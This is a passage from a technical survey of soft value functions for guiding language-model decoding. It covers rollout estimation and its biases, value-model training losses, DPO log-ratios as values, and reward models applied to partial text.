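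A finite penalty also limits how well V separates very bad prefixes. Desirability cannot fall below exp(−C/β), which is 0.0067 for C = 5 and β = 1. Prefixes with harm probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ in desirability by only 13%, whereas they would differ tenfold under an infinite penalty. At β = 5, even prefixes with harm probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 differ by only 15%.

V also barely reflects how bad the bad endings are. For a prefix with a 1% chance of harm and β = 1, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 leaves V at −0.010, while the mean value falls from −0.1 to −10. This hardly matters under exact guidance, which makes the harmful ending very rare with either penalty. But it matters a great deal if a sampler uses V to choose one token and then stops steering.

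Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, address rare bad outcomes in image generators by adding the *conditional value at risk* to the objective. This is the average cost over, for example, the worst 5% of outputs. The formula for the soft value stays the same, but the cost in it rises faster above a threshold. In their image experiments, this improved the worst outputs while keeping the average cost competitive. For a single yes/no harm that occurs in fewer than one output in 20, replacing the average cost with this 5% measure is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by 20. If the penalty is already large, V barely changes, so the method is more useful when harms vary in severity.

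### What the number leaves out

Exact values can only be as good as the reward they are based on. Suppose that on a hostile prompt, 1% of the base model's responses are acceptable, 98% are harmful responses that the classifier detects, and 1% are harmful responses that it misses. Perfect guidance toward responses that pass the classifier would make half of the responses to that prompt harmful.

V also leaves out endings that the base model never produces, and gives almost no weight to those it very rarely produces. If one ending in a billion has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0, that ending noticeably affects V only when β is below about 0.05. A prefix can have a low value even though a sensible person could fix the response with one sentence, because the base model would hardly ever write that sentence.

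The value also does not show why it is low. A desirability of 0.1 could mean that the response is likely to include dangerous instructions, an insult or someone's home address. It could also mean that the prompt was hostile and the response so far contains nothing harmful. Comparing the value with that of the prompt alone distinguishes this last case from the others, but does not identify the kind of harm.

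Finally, V does not measure variety. A prefix with a single acceptable ending of probability 0.9 has the same desirability as one with a million acceptable endings whose probabilities add up to 0.9. This changes if the sampler also uses a *sampling temperature* T, a common setting that raises the base probabilities to the power 1/T, which flattens them when T is above 1. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) derives the best sampler that meets minimum levels of variety and plausibility. The value function in that paper weights each continuation by its base probability raised to the power 1/T, so at T = 1 it is the ordinary soft value. At T = 2, a prefix with 100 equally likely endings gets ten times the weight of a prefix with one certain ending, even if every ending earns the same reward. A program that combines guidance with a sampling temperature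 other than 1 therefore needs different values to be exact.

### Values inside a language model's own probabilities

The change in soft value that a token causes, β · log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)), is the token's *soft advantage*. If a fine-tuned model is close to π*, the same formula estimates the advantages from that model's probabilities and the reference model's, without a separate value model. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) develops this for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model only on people's preferences between pairs of complete responses, yet the resulting model's probabilities give a soft advantage for every token.

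The identity does not depend on DPO. Take any fine-tuned model π and define the reward of a complete response as r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Yuan and colleagues prove that for every prefix

β log( π(s)/π_ref(s) ) = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) given s ]

where π(s) is the probability that π writes the response part of s, and the average runs over the base model's continuations. The base probabilities cancel inside the average, leaving the total probability that π gives to completions of s, divided by π_ref(s). The log-ratio is therefore an exact soft value for the reward that the two models jointly define. This holds even if the training went badly, in which case the ratio gives exact values for a bad reward.

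This measure gives every bare prompt a value of zero. If π is the target for some original reward, the ratio equals V(s) − V(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the constant V(s₀) when it uses ratios from a small pair of models to guide a larger one. Dropping it is harmless for comparing responses to one prompt, but the ratio cannot show that one prompt is more dangerous than another. Ratios from a small pair also summarise the endings the small base model would write, which may differ from the large model's.

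We also can't tell from a low ratio whether the token itself earned a low reward or lowered the soft value. Rafailov and colleagues show that if the reward can arrive at any token, the ratio equals the token's own reward plus the change in soft value. Many ways of spreading a reward over a response lead to the same model and the same ratios.

To test whether the ratios identify meaningful tokens, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The ratios differed at the tokens with the errors and stayed similar elsewhere. They describe this as a qualitative indication and call for larger studies.

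The model was also used to search for its most probable summaries, which the paper's derivation shows is equivalent to searching with the learned reward and value. When the search kept the five most promising partial summaries at each step, GPT-4 preferred the output to the reference summary 10 to 15 percentage points more often. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered this rate, a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

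An ordinary language model must contain something like a soft value as well. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare language models with *energy-based models*, which give each complete response a score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to single decisions, where the negative of the soft value of an action serves as its energy. Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model over responses of limited length corresponds to exactly one function for scoring next tokens:

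score of token a after s = immediate reward of a + soft value of the prefix sa

Here the soft value is the logarithm of a sum over all possible continuations, without a separate base model. The token scores of a model that predicts the next token perfectly therefore already reflect every possible ending. Computing the rewards from the token scores takes work proportional to the response length, but the reverse takes work that grows exponentially with it.

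Blondel and colleagues checked the correspondence on synthetic models small enough to compute every sum exactly. A next-token model and an energy-based model reached the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The theorem assumes that a network can represent the required function and that training finds it. The researchers acknowledge that this is demanding, because the network must compute a sum over possible continuations from only the preceding tokens.

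Blondel and colleagues conclude that the next-token training objective is sound and that failures come from not reaching its minimum, whereas earlier researchers had argued that this training is inherently short-sighted. Zhou and colleagues tested a puzzle that shows how large such a failure can be. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step requires looking ahead. Models trained on next tokens learned to pick a first step at random and follow that path, so with five paths they were right a fifth of the time. Two standard kinds of fine-tuning did no better, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero. Guidance by a separately trained value model solved the puzzle almost perfectly, with either the soft value or the mean value.

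## Estimating the value from sampled continuations

The most direct way to estimate the soft value of a prefix is to sample. A program draws K rollouts y₁, …, y_K from the base model after a prefix s, scores each finished response, and computes

ĥ(s) = (1/K) · Σ_k exp(r(y_k)/β)  and  V̂(s) = β log ĥ(s)

If the target is the base model conditioned on an acceptable response, ĥ(s) is the share of rollouts that end acceptably. This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its expected value is h(s), even with K = 1. However, its logarithm is biased, and so are the token probabilities computed from the estimate.

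### Why the logarithm comes out low

The logarithm curves downward, so an underestimate lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it. If h is 0.5 and the estimates are 0.25 and 0.75 equally often, they average to the right number, but their logarithms average −0.84 and log 0.5 is −0.69. By Jensen's inequality, the error always has this direction. A second-order expansion, which statisticians call the delta method, gives its approximate size:

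E[log ĥ] ≈ log h − Var/(2K·h²)

Here Var is the variance of exp(r/β) over single rollouts. Papagiannis and colleagues derive the same correction for their estimator. The shortfall in V̂ is β times as large.

If a share q of the endings is acceptable and the rest have zero weight, Var/h² is (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.5 and K = 16, the shortfall is about 0.03 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to underestimating h by 3%. With q = 0.1 the formula gives 0.28, but it no longer applies, because 18.5% of batches contain no acceptable ending and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The same can happen at q = 0.5, but only in one batch out of 65,536. A finite penalty keeps the estimate finite, but it can still be far too low. With q = 0.1, β = 1 and a reward of −5 for harm, a batch of 16 harmful rollouts gives V̂ = −5 when the true value is −2.24, and the average shortfall is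 0.45 instead of the formula's 0.25.

Discarding the empty batches would create an error in the other direction, since the remaining ones average 0.123 instead of 0.1. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) instead adds a small constant to the estimate before taking the logarithm, and chooses the constant by validation performance. This keeps the logarithm finite and limits the effect of noise, but it also shrinks the differences between poor prefixes. With a constant of 0.01, desirabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 become 0.011 and 0.0101, so a tenfold difference falls to 9%.

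A program that uses V̂ only to weight the next token avoids the logarithm's bias, because exponentiating V̂/β recovers ĥ. The bias matters if the program averages several values of V̂, compares V̂ with a fixed threshold, or trains a model to predict V̂. It also differs between siblings, so it doesn't cancel when the program compares them. At K = 16, the bias is 0.03 nats for a prefix with q = 0.5 but only 0.002 nats for one with q = 0.95.

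The *jackknife* is a standard way to reduce such a bias. It recomputes the estimate K times, leaving out one rollout each time, and combines the results:

corrected estimate = K · (estimate from all rollouts) − (K − 1) · (average leave-one-out estimate)

This correction cancels the part of the bias that shrinks like 1/K, leaving a part that shrinks like 1/K². It works poorly for the logarithm when acceptable endings are rare, because leaving out the only acceptable ending in a batch leaves no acceptable endings. At q = 0.1 and K = 16, just over half of all batches have at most one acceptable ending. The bias may also be too small to matter. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that estimates the logarithm of a similar average from samples, and the resulting bias had no visible effect on its training curves.

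### How many rollouts the average needs

Zhou and colleagues prove that for a yes/no reward, the relative variance Var/h² never exceeds (1 − q)/q, however small β is. Estimation is much harder with graded rewards, because a small β lets a few continuations with very high rewards dominate the average. For example, if the rewards after a prefix are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the average of exp(r/β) depends mostly on rewards about 1/β standard deviations above the mean.

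| β | Rewards that matter most | Share of rollouts at least that good | Relative variance of exp(r/β) | Rollouts for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 standard deviation above the mean | 16% | 1.7 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 2 above | 2.3% | 54 | 5,400 |
| 0.25 | 4 above | 0.003% | 8.9 million | 890 million |

With 16 rollouts and β = 0.25, almost every batch misses the endings that determine the true value, so its estimate is far too low. Very rarely, a batch contains one of them and its estimate is far too high. The estimator is still unbiased because these errors cancel on average, but a single estimate is unreliable.

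### Unbiased estimates can bias the choice of token

Token guidance divides each token's weight by the sum of the weights. The average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, so noise in the estimates changes how often each token appears. Suppose two siblings, A and B, have equal base probabilities. Rollouts from A always score 0.5, while rollouts from B score 1 or 0 with equal chance. Both have a desirability of 0.5, so exact guidance picks each half the time. With one rollout each, B scores 1 half the time, and guidance then picks it with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. Otherwise B scores 0 and guidance never picks it, so B is picked a third of the time overall.

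An overestimate of B also raises the sum in the denominator, which dampens its effect. With two rollouts per token B's share is 41.7%, with four it is 46.3%, and with eight 48.3%. To second order, if a token has exact guided probability p_a and its estimated desirability has relative variance v_a, then

average guided probability ≈ p_a · (1 − p_a·v_a + Σ_b p_b²·v_b)

For a yes/no reward and equal numbers of rollouts, p_a·v_a is proportional to the token's base probability times its chance of an unacceptable ending. The tokens that lose probability are therefore those that account for most of the base model's unacceptable endings. In the earlier example, where 80% of responses start with the risky token A and 20% with the safer B, exact guidance picks A 67.8% of the time. Sampling with 16 rollouts per token picks A about 67% of the time, and sampling with one rollout per token picks it about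 42% of the time if the program redraws whenever both rollouts fail. The noise makes the sampler pick B more often than the target does, so it produces fewer acceptable responses that begin with A.

If the program draws fresh rollouts at every prefix, this bias is the only effect of the noise on the distribution of responses. The individual probabilities vary between runs, but a token's frequency over many runs equals its average guided probability. If the program instead reuses stored estimates, an unrepresentative batch of rollouts distorts every response that passes through the same prefix.

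Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, measured how much the correction helps in practice. Their target is the base model's distribution over responses raised to the fourth power and normalised, which is the usual target distribution if the reward is the base model's own log-probability and β is 1/3. They prove that the bias in the token probabilities shrinks like 1/K, and that applying a jackknife directly to these probabilities reduces this to 1/K². In the A and B example, the jackknife with two rollouts each gives B exactly its correct probability of 50%. Across three models and three benchmarks, leaving out the jackknife lowered results by 4.29% on average. The corrected probabilities always sum to 1, but some can be negative, so a program needs a rule for handling negative values.

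These rollouts require a lot of computation. Guiding a 500-token response one token at a time, with 20 candidate tokens at each step and 16 rollouts per candidate, takes 160,000 rollouts. At an average of about 250 tokens each, they total 40 million tokens, enough for 80,000 complete responses. Rejection sampling with that many tokens would usually find an acceptable response even if only one in 20,000 were acceptable. Ji and colleagues reduce the computation by choosing among blocks of 192 tokens, with eight candidates and eight rollouts for each. Their method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics from 49.8% to 70.8%. They report times of 0.22 and 0.25 minutes per prompt for two other 7-billion-parameter models, and 0.36 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model. Considering only the most likely candidates also introduces an error, which grows with the probability of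 the tokens left out and accumulates over the response.

### Picking the highest estimate

Many systems take the candidate with the highest estimated value instead of sampling in proportion to the estimates. This reverses the effect of noise, so candidates with variable scores are picked too often instead of too rarely. Suppose there is one sibling like A, which always scores 0.5, and ten like B, which score 1 or 0 with equal probability. All eleven are equally good, so each should be picked 9.1% of the time. With one rollout each, proportional sampling picks A slightly too often, 10.2% of the time. Taking the highest estimate picks A only if all ten of the others score 0, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

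The winner's estimate is also too high. If 20 siblings each lead to an acceptable ending half of the time, and the program runs 16 rollouts for each, the highest observed success rate will be 73% on average, even though that sibling's true rate is 50%. Economists call this the winner's curse. The same effect can hide a better candidate. Suppose one of the 20 siblings has a true rate of 80%, the other 19 stay at 50%, and the program runs four rollouts for each. At least one of the 19 weaker siblings then gets a perfect score 71% of the time, and the program finds the best candidate only about a quarter of the time.

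More candidates make the overestimate worse unless the number of rollouts per candidate grows too. A second, independent set of rollouts for the selected candidate gives an unbiased estimate of its value, but doesn't correct the selection if another candidate was better.

### Errors that remain with any number of rollouts

Replacing the soft value with the mean value underestimates the value of every prefix whose endings vary in reward. For a prefix that leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, exp(mean value/β) is too low by 0.1% at β = 10, by 11% at β = 1, and by a factor of 74 at β = 0.1. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the soft value but then uses the mean, describing it as a common choice when β is small and as a help against numerical instability. The table above confirms the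 instability, but the substitution is also least accurate when β is small.

One study used models that generate DNA sequences by starting from a fully masked sequence and filling it in. To estimate the mean reward with less computation, it drew each missing position independently from the network's current predictions instead of running the full generation process. Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 50 brought the estimates steadily closer to those from full rollouts. A method that needs even less computation, scoring only the network's current prediction of the finished sequence, remained clearly biased even near the end of generation.

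Bobbili and colleagues make a similar substitution in work on preferences. They train a model to predict the average probability that a prefix's endings beat the reference response, whereas the exact formula at β = 1 uses the average odds. If one ending wins 99% of comparisons and another wins 50%, the average odds are 50, but the average probability is 74.5%, which corresponds to odds of only 2.9.

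Stopping rollouts early saves tokens but leaves unfinished text to score. In Ji and colleagues' method, the reward builds up token by token, so a shortened rollout still has a partial score. The missing part leaves an error that they cannot bound without further assumptions about the model. If a safety reward arrives only at the end, a shortened rollout has no score, so a value model must provide one. *ReST-RL* (2025) argues that stopping after one step and applying a value model gives a less noisy estimate than full rollouts. In the example with A and B as risky and safe first tokens, the variance is 0.242 for a full rollout from the prompt and 0.032 for looking one token ahead and using exact values.

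*ReST-RL* optimistically assumes that the value model is unbiased and as accurate on partial text as the reward model is on finished text. If the value model rated A at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the estimate for the prompt would converge to 0.79 instead of 0.59, an error of 0.2. The average of six full rollouts already has a standard error of 0.2, so more than six full rollouts would give a more accurate estimate.

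Sharing rollouts between prefixes has a similar drawback. Papagiannis and colleagues analyse an estimator that keeps one number for each combination of token and position, regardless of the preceding text. With more data, it converges to an average over all the prefixes that end in that token. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* keeps only one score per vocabulary token, which is close to optimal only if a token's effect on the soft value hardly depends on its context. This is a strong assumption for safety, since the same word can begin a refusal or a set of dangerous instructions.

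### Rollouts from a different model

The definition of desirability requires rollouts from the base model. Several methods use a better-behaved model instead. The rationale is that the guided system will also behave better than the base model. In *Transfer Q*, Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) aim to estimate the expected reward under the best possible continuation. They argue that mean rewards from base-model rollouts are a poor substitute for it, so they sample continuations from an already aligned model. Their method achieved up to 1.45 times the average reward of controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues). However, their method also starts from the aligned model's token probabilities instead of the base model's, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rollouts contributed.

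*Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with several base-model rollouts per prompt, because value estimates from a single rollout are very noisy. It then uses the value function to guide the sampling of new responses, refits the function to the rewards of those responses, and repeats. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the guided responses to the base model's 77.5% of the time.

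Both methods average the plain reward. The soft value uses an exponential average, which already accounts for future steering, so the continuations should not be sampled from the better-behaved model unless the formula also changes. In the example with risky A and safe B, rollouts from the exact target always end acceptably, so both tokens would score 1. Guidance would then leave A at its base probability of 80% instead of reducing it to 67.8%, which is the same mistake that hard masking makes. Averaging the plain reward over target rollouts also overestimates the soft value, by β times the KL divergence of the target's continuations from the base model's.

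*Importance sampling* corrects for the change of model. If the rollouts come from a model b, the program multiplies each score by a ratio of probabilities:

h(s) = E_b[ exp(r(y)/β) · π_ref(y | s)/b(y | s) ]

The identity holds if b can produce every continuation that contributes to h. If b is the target itself, every weighted score equals h(s), so a single rollout gives the exact answer, although computing the ratio would require already knowing h. A model that usually produces the rare acceptable endings can therefore give a much less noisy estimate than ordinary rollouts.

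The ratio can make the estimate unreliable because it is a product over all remaining tokens. Papagiannis and colleagues show that the possible range of the weights grows exponentially with the remaining length. If each token's ratio varies independently with a relative variance of only 1%, the product has a relative variance of 1.7 after 100 tokens and 144 after 500. Sixteen rollouts are too few to give a useful estimate at 500 tokens. The method works best when continuations are short or when model b stays very close to the base model.

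### Learning the whole distribution of rewards

The value model in Zhou and colleagues' Q♯ learns to predict the distribution of final rewards, and a program then applies β to compute the soft value from that distribution. The model predicts a single probability for a yes/no reward; for graded rewards, it can divide the range into bins and predict a probability for each. Training uses each sampled reward as it is, so a small β doesn't produce enormous training targets.

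The prefixes and continuations can also come from different models. The program writes the beginning of a response with the current guided model, switches to the base model at a random point, and records the reward. The training prefixes therefore resemble those that occur during guided generation, while the continuations still come from the base model, as the definition requires. Zhou and colleagues tested these choices on validation problems, guiding the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 on MATH.

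| Training of the value model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, one round | 81.4% | 65.4% |
| Reward distribution, one round | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| Same, but using only the prefix at the switch | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| Reward distribution, two rounds | 83.5% | 68.5% |

Predicting the reward distribution gained one or two percentage points over training with squared error. The reward was yes/no, so both versions estimated the same single probability, and the gain therefore came from a better-suited training loss. The comparison doesn't measure the advantage for graded rewards, where the distribution contains much more information than its mean.

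A learned value model moves the sampling from generation to training. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 responses per training question in each round and dropped questions on which all 16 were correct or all were wrong. This filter would also remove most prompts that very rarely lead to harmful responses. During generation, their 1-billion-parameter value model scores the 20 most likely next tokens in one extra pass. Estimating those values directly, with 16 rollouts per token, would take 320 rollouts. The same value model raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

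A learned distribution must still estimate the probabilities of rare, high rewards accurately when β is small. If the best ending has a probability of 1% and the model predicts 2%, the estimated desirability nearly doubles. Bins add a rounding error because two rewards in the same bin can differ by the bin's full width. With β = 0.1, a width of 0.1 can change the desirability by a factor of 2.7. A small β also weakens Zhou and colleagues' guarantee for general rewards, where the error bound can grow exponentially in 1/β. For yes/no rewards, the bound depends on how rare success is and not on β.

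## Training a model to predict the value

A value model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal activations into a single number. Since nobody knows the true desirability h, training compares this number with a substitute, and each substitute leads to a different kind of error. The available substitutes are the rewards of finished responses, the model's own estimates one token later, samples from the target distribution, and people's preferences between responses.

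### Regression on finished responses

The simplest method samples complete responses from the base model and labels every prefix with the final outcome. For a yes/no attribute, Yang and Klein minimise the cross-entropy

loss = −o · log ĥ(s) − (1 − o) · log(1 − ĥ(s))

where o is 1 if the finished text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. If 30% of the continuations of a prefix have the attribute, the average loss is lowest at ĥ = 0.3. Each label is a single-rollout estimate, and the network does the averaging. It has to average over similar prefixes, because a long prefix almost never appears twice.

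For their couplets, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2 Medium. They trained separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, and multiplied the three predictions. The training texts contained almost no correct couplets, but each requirement on its own was common enough to learn. The product is exact only if the requirements are independent given the prefix. If two requirements each hold half of the time, the product is a quarter, but the true probability that both hold could be anywhere from zero to a half.

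For general rewards, Mudgal and colleagues use squared error:

loss = ½ · Σ_t (V̂(s_t) − r(y))²

Training on these noisy labels provably converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the exact mean value as its label. This is because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the labels. The model therefore learns the mean value when the label is r(y), and h when the label is exp(r(y)/β).

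The remaining error comes from having too few samples and from the limits of the network. A 500-token response supplies 500 training prefixes but only one independent outcome. The network can read a prefix and output values for all possible next tokens at once, or read the prefix with one candidate token attached and output one value. Zhou and colleagues found the second design about one percentage point more accurate on both of their mathematics benchmarks. They suggest that spending more computation on each token helps.

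### Which errors a loss counts

The choice between squared error on h and squared error on V decides which prefixes the network learns well. If the estimate is ĥ = e · h, with e the error factor, then

(ĥ − h)² = h² · (e − 1)²  and  (V̂ − V)² = β² · (log e)²

Token guidance depends on the ratios between siblings' estimates, so an error affects sampling through the factor e. Squared error on V penalises a given factor equally at every prefix, whereas squared error on h scales the penalty by h², so prefixes with low desirability contribute very little to the loss. The table shows the penalty for an estimate that is twice the true value.

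| Loss | True h = 0.4 | True h = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on h | 0.16 | 0.000016 |
| Cross-entropy, above its minimum | 0.38 | 0.0012 |
| Squared error on log h | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A network with limited capacity mainly reduces the errors that add most to its training loss. When trained with squared error on h, it fits poorly at prefixes from which acceptable endings are rare, even though exact guidance changes token probabilities most at those prefixes. Cross-entropy reduces this problem because its penalty for a given relative error shrinks roughly in proportion to h rather than h².

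The imbalance is worse for graded rewards with a small β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a prefix that always earns 1 has a desirability of about 22,000, and one that always earns 0.5 has a desirability of 148. A 10% error on the better prefix adds 220 times as much to the squared error as estimating zero for the other.

Squared error on V has no such imbalance, but it needs labels that already average over continuations. Individual rewards can't serve as labels because the logarithm of exp(r/β) is r/β, and regression on these logarithms gives the mean value again.

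### Bellman and path-consistency losses

The averaging equation for h provides such a label. Zhao and colleagues describe a loss that compares the estimate at a prefix with the average estimate over its next tokens:

loss = [ log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · ĥ(sa) − log ĥ(s) ]²

At a complete response, the label is r(y)/β. During each update, the program holds the first term fixed, so the estimate at s moves toward the later estimates and not the other way round. Mudgal and colleagues use the same idea with a plain average of values, which gives the mean value.

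This loss needs no new rollouts. It uses the base model only for its next-token probabilities, so the training text can come from any source, as long as the complete responses have scores. Summing over next tokens also removes the noise of sampling one of them.

With a Bellman loss, information about the reward enters only at the end of a response and has to travel back token by token. A model that gives the same number to every unfinished prefix satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere except at the last token, so its average loss on a 500-token response may look small even though it has learned nothing useful. Small mismatches also compound. If each estimate is 1% higher than the average over its next tokens, the estimate at the start of a 500-token response is 145 times too high. Zhou and colleagues avoid Bellman losses because the labels change as the model learns, which often makes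 training unstable. Zhu and Lu describe Bellman losses as controlling local error, the mismatch between neighbouring prefixes, and regression on rollouts as controlling global error, the distance from the true value.

Path-consistency losses check a longer stretch of text at once. Adding up the earlier formula for one token's change in soft value, from a prefix s to a later prefix s′ that extends it, gives

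V(s′) − V(s) = β · log( π*(stretch) / π_ref(stretch) )

where the probabilities are those of writing the tokens between s and s′. The loss penalises squared violations of this equation, with a trained sampler in place of π*. Information about the reward can then cross many tokens in one update, but errors in the sampler also affect the value.

### Contrastive training

Zhao and colleagues' own method, *contrastive twist learning*, compares whole distributions of prefixes. At each length, the estimate ĥ implies a distribution over prefixes, proportional to π_ref(s) · ĥ(s). The loss is the KL divergence of the target's prefix distribution from this implied one, summed over all lengths. Each update raises log ĥ on prefixes from the target and lowers it on prefixes from the implied distribution. The two effects cancel once the distributions match. This direction of the KL divergence heavily penalises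 giving almost no probability to prefixes that are likely under the target. Zhao and colleagues chose it hoping that early mistakes would not rule out promising partial responses.

The method needs samples from the target, the distribution that the value model is supposed to help sample. For a yes/no condition that is not too rare, rejection sampling provides them. Otherwise, the program generates a batch of complete responses, weights them by their true rewards with a correction for how it sampled them, and cuts them into prefixes. Because the weights in a batch always add up to one, the least poor responses still serve as examples of the target when every response is poor but has nonzero weight.

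Density-ratio classification, used in a method called SIXO, turns the same comparison into a yes/no task. A classifier learns to tell prefixes of target responses from prefixes of base-model responses. With equal numbers of both, the best classifier's odds are

π*(s)/π_ref(s) = h(s)/h(s₀)

so they give the desirability relative to that of the prompt. In the earlier two-token example, A starts 67.8% of target responses and 80% of base responses. The classifier should therefore say "target" for A with probability 0.459. The odds are 0.847, which is the ratio that guidance needs.

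In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared four losses on small language models. The tasks were to write toxic stories, to write one-star reviews, and to fill in 15 tokens before a given ending. The table shows the KL divergence of token guidance from the target, so lower is better.

| Loss | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Density ratio | 1.71 | 0.73 | 20.3 |
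| Bellman | 1.52 | 0.94 | 31.4 |
| Classification of rollouts | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |

Classifying rollouts did worst on all three tasks. A likely reason is that base-model rollouts rarely show the behaviour in question, whereas the contrastive and density-ratio losses concentrate on examples of it. The density-ratio loss did best at filling in text, where exact target samples are easy to get because any text the base model writes is a correct example for its own ending. Its negative examples are also exact, because they come from the base model, while contrastive learning has to approximate them. Even so, the density-ratio loss remained 20 nats from the target, compared with 13.3 for a model fine-tuned directly on target samples.

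### Learning from preference pairs

When people or a judge model only compare responses, developers can fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train a value model on its rewards. Bobbili and colleagues skip the reward model. The current guided model starts a response and stops at a random point. The base model then writes a reference ending by always taking the most probable token. It also writes several other endings by ordinary sampling. A judge decides whether each sampled ending beats the reference, and the researchers train the value model on these yes/no labels with cross-entropy loss.

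The earlier formula, which uses the odds of beating a reference, ranks siblings correctly only if they are compared with the same reference. Suppose token A leads to good endings and token B to bad ones. If the endings after each token were compared only with that token's own reference, both tokens might win half of their comparisons.

On GSM8K, Bobbili and colleagues' method reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for Zhou and colleagues' method with true correctness labels. Fitting a reward model and then applying Zhou and colleagues' method gave 67.2%, below the unguided model's 69.1%. Bobbili and colleagues found the reward model sensitive to the amount of training data. Their own method moved further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 6.15 compared with 2.65. They attribute this to using feedback from a language model instead of a rule that checks the answer.

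### Reward models applied to unfinished text

Many developers already have a reward model for complete responses, and the cheapest form of guidance applies it to fragments. A 2024 method called ARGS adds the reward model's score for each candidate prefix to the base model's log-probability. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such scores can be arbitrary. The usual training loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

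loss = −log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. No unfinished text appears in this loss, so changing the scores of prefixes leaves it unchanged. A reward model could fit the preferences perfectly and give zero to every unfinished text. Guidance with this model would follow the base model until the last token.

The theorem is about what the training guarantees. In practice, a network that recognises insults in complete responses will probably recognise them in fragments too. In Rashid and colleagues' tests on summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 to 1.57. But the loss does not train the network to predict insults that have not yet appeared.

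Rashid and colleagues instead train on prefixes. They compare the first i tokens of the preferred response with the first i of the rejected one, and give each prefix the label of its full response. According to their analysis, with unlimited data the difference between two prefix scores equals the log-odds that a response continuing the first prefix is preferred to one continuing the second.

A single score per prefix can't always satisfy that condition. Suppose prefix X always leads to a reward of 0, Y leads to 4 or −4 with equal probability, and Z always leads to 4. Y beats X half of the time, so X and Y need equal scores. But Z beats X 98% of the time and Y only 75% of the time, so X and Y also need different scores. The continuations also come from the preference data, not the base model. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler doesn't reproduce the target for complete responses.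 Its next-token probabilities combine two policies, each optimised for a different prefix length.

With GPT-2 Large as the base model, training on prefixes raised the average reward of the summaries to 2.36, compared with 2.2 for choosing the best of ten complete responses and 2.41 for reinforcement learning. In the dialogue test, which used Llama 2 7B, the guidance methods all scored between −1.08 and −0.88, with standard errors of about 0.2, too large to tell the methods apart.

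### Values inside an autoregressive reward model

*GenARM* (2024) gives every prefix a definite score by building the reward out of tokens. Its reward model is itself a language model, π_θ, and the reward of a response is the sum of its log-probabilities:

r(y) = Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | s_{t−1})

*PARM* (2025) describes training this reward model on preferences between complete responses. Guidance multiplies the base probability of each token by π_θ(a | s) raised to the power 1/β. One pass through the reward model scores the whole vocabulary, which takes much less compute than scoring candidates one by one. According to *UniARM* (2026), *GenARM* handles several objectives by using one model for each and combining them with adjustable weights, while *PARM* combines the parameters that encode the objectives.

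Prefix scores are no longer arbitrary, but they are still not soft values for the base model. If π_θ fits the preferences perfectly, the probability it gives a complete response y is proportional to exp(r*(y)), where r* is the true reward. Its probability for a prefix is then proportional to the sum of exp(r*) over all completions, counting each once, whereas desirability weights each completion by its probability under the base model.

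Suppose tokens A and B can each be followed by a good completion or a bad one, and the rewards for these completions are the same after either token. The base model produces the good completion 99% of the time after A and half of the time after B. The autoregressive reward model gives A and B the same score, although A is nearly twice as desirable if only good completions are acceptable. DPO's log-ratios avoid this problem because they divide by the reference model's probabilities.

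### Probes on hidden states

A *probe* is a small predictor, often a single linear layer, that reads the activations of a frozen language model. It can be trained with any of the losses above. Because the base model computes these activations anyway, a probe adds little computation, which also makes it attractive for safety filtering. But a probe can only use information that the activations hold in an easily readable form, and more training data doesn't remove this limit. Bobbili and colleagues avoid the limit in their theoretical guarantee by assuming that the reward is a linear function of activations near the model's last layer.

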